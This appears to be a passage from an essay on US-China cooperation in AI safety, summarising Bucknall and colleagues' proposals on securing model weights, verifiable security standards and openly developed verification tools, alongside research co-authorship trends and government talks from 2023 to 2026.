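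To secure model weights, Bucknall and colleagues suggest shared standards, with each company keeping its actual measures confidential. Countries have done this with cryptography, agreeing on international standards while keeping their own secure implementations. The researchers also propose methods that would let a third party confirm that a company's security is adequate without access to the weights, with nuclear inspections as a precedent.

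Joint development is also risky, because a state could build a hidden flaw into a verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing such tools openly and paying people who find flaws in them. This applies Kerckhoffs's principle to rival states. Neither state would trust a secret tool that the other had helped to make, so both have a reason to want the design published.

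American and Chinese researchers already work together. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, and it stayed there through the rest of the period covered by Bucknall and colleagues' data. Americans still wrote most of their papers without foreign partners.

The two governments have done much less. Their presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023, and officials held separate talks on it in Geneva in May 2024. That November the presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise is easy to make because neither country has to open its command systems to the other, but this also makes it hard to check whether the other is keeping it.

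The governments announced another AI dialogue in September 2026. A common outline for safety cases and an agreed definition of an AI incident would be realistic early goals for it. Neither would require a government to show the other a model, a data centre or an unfixed weakness.
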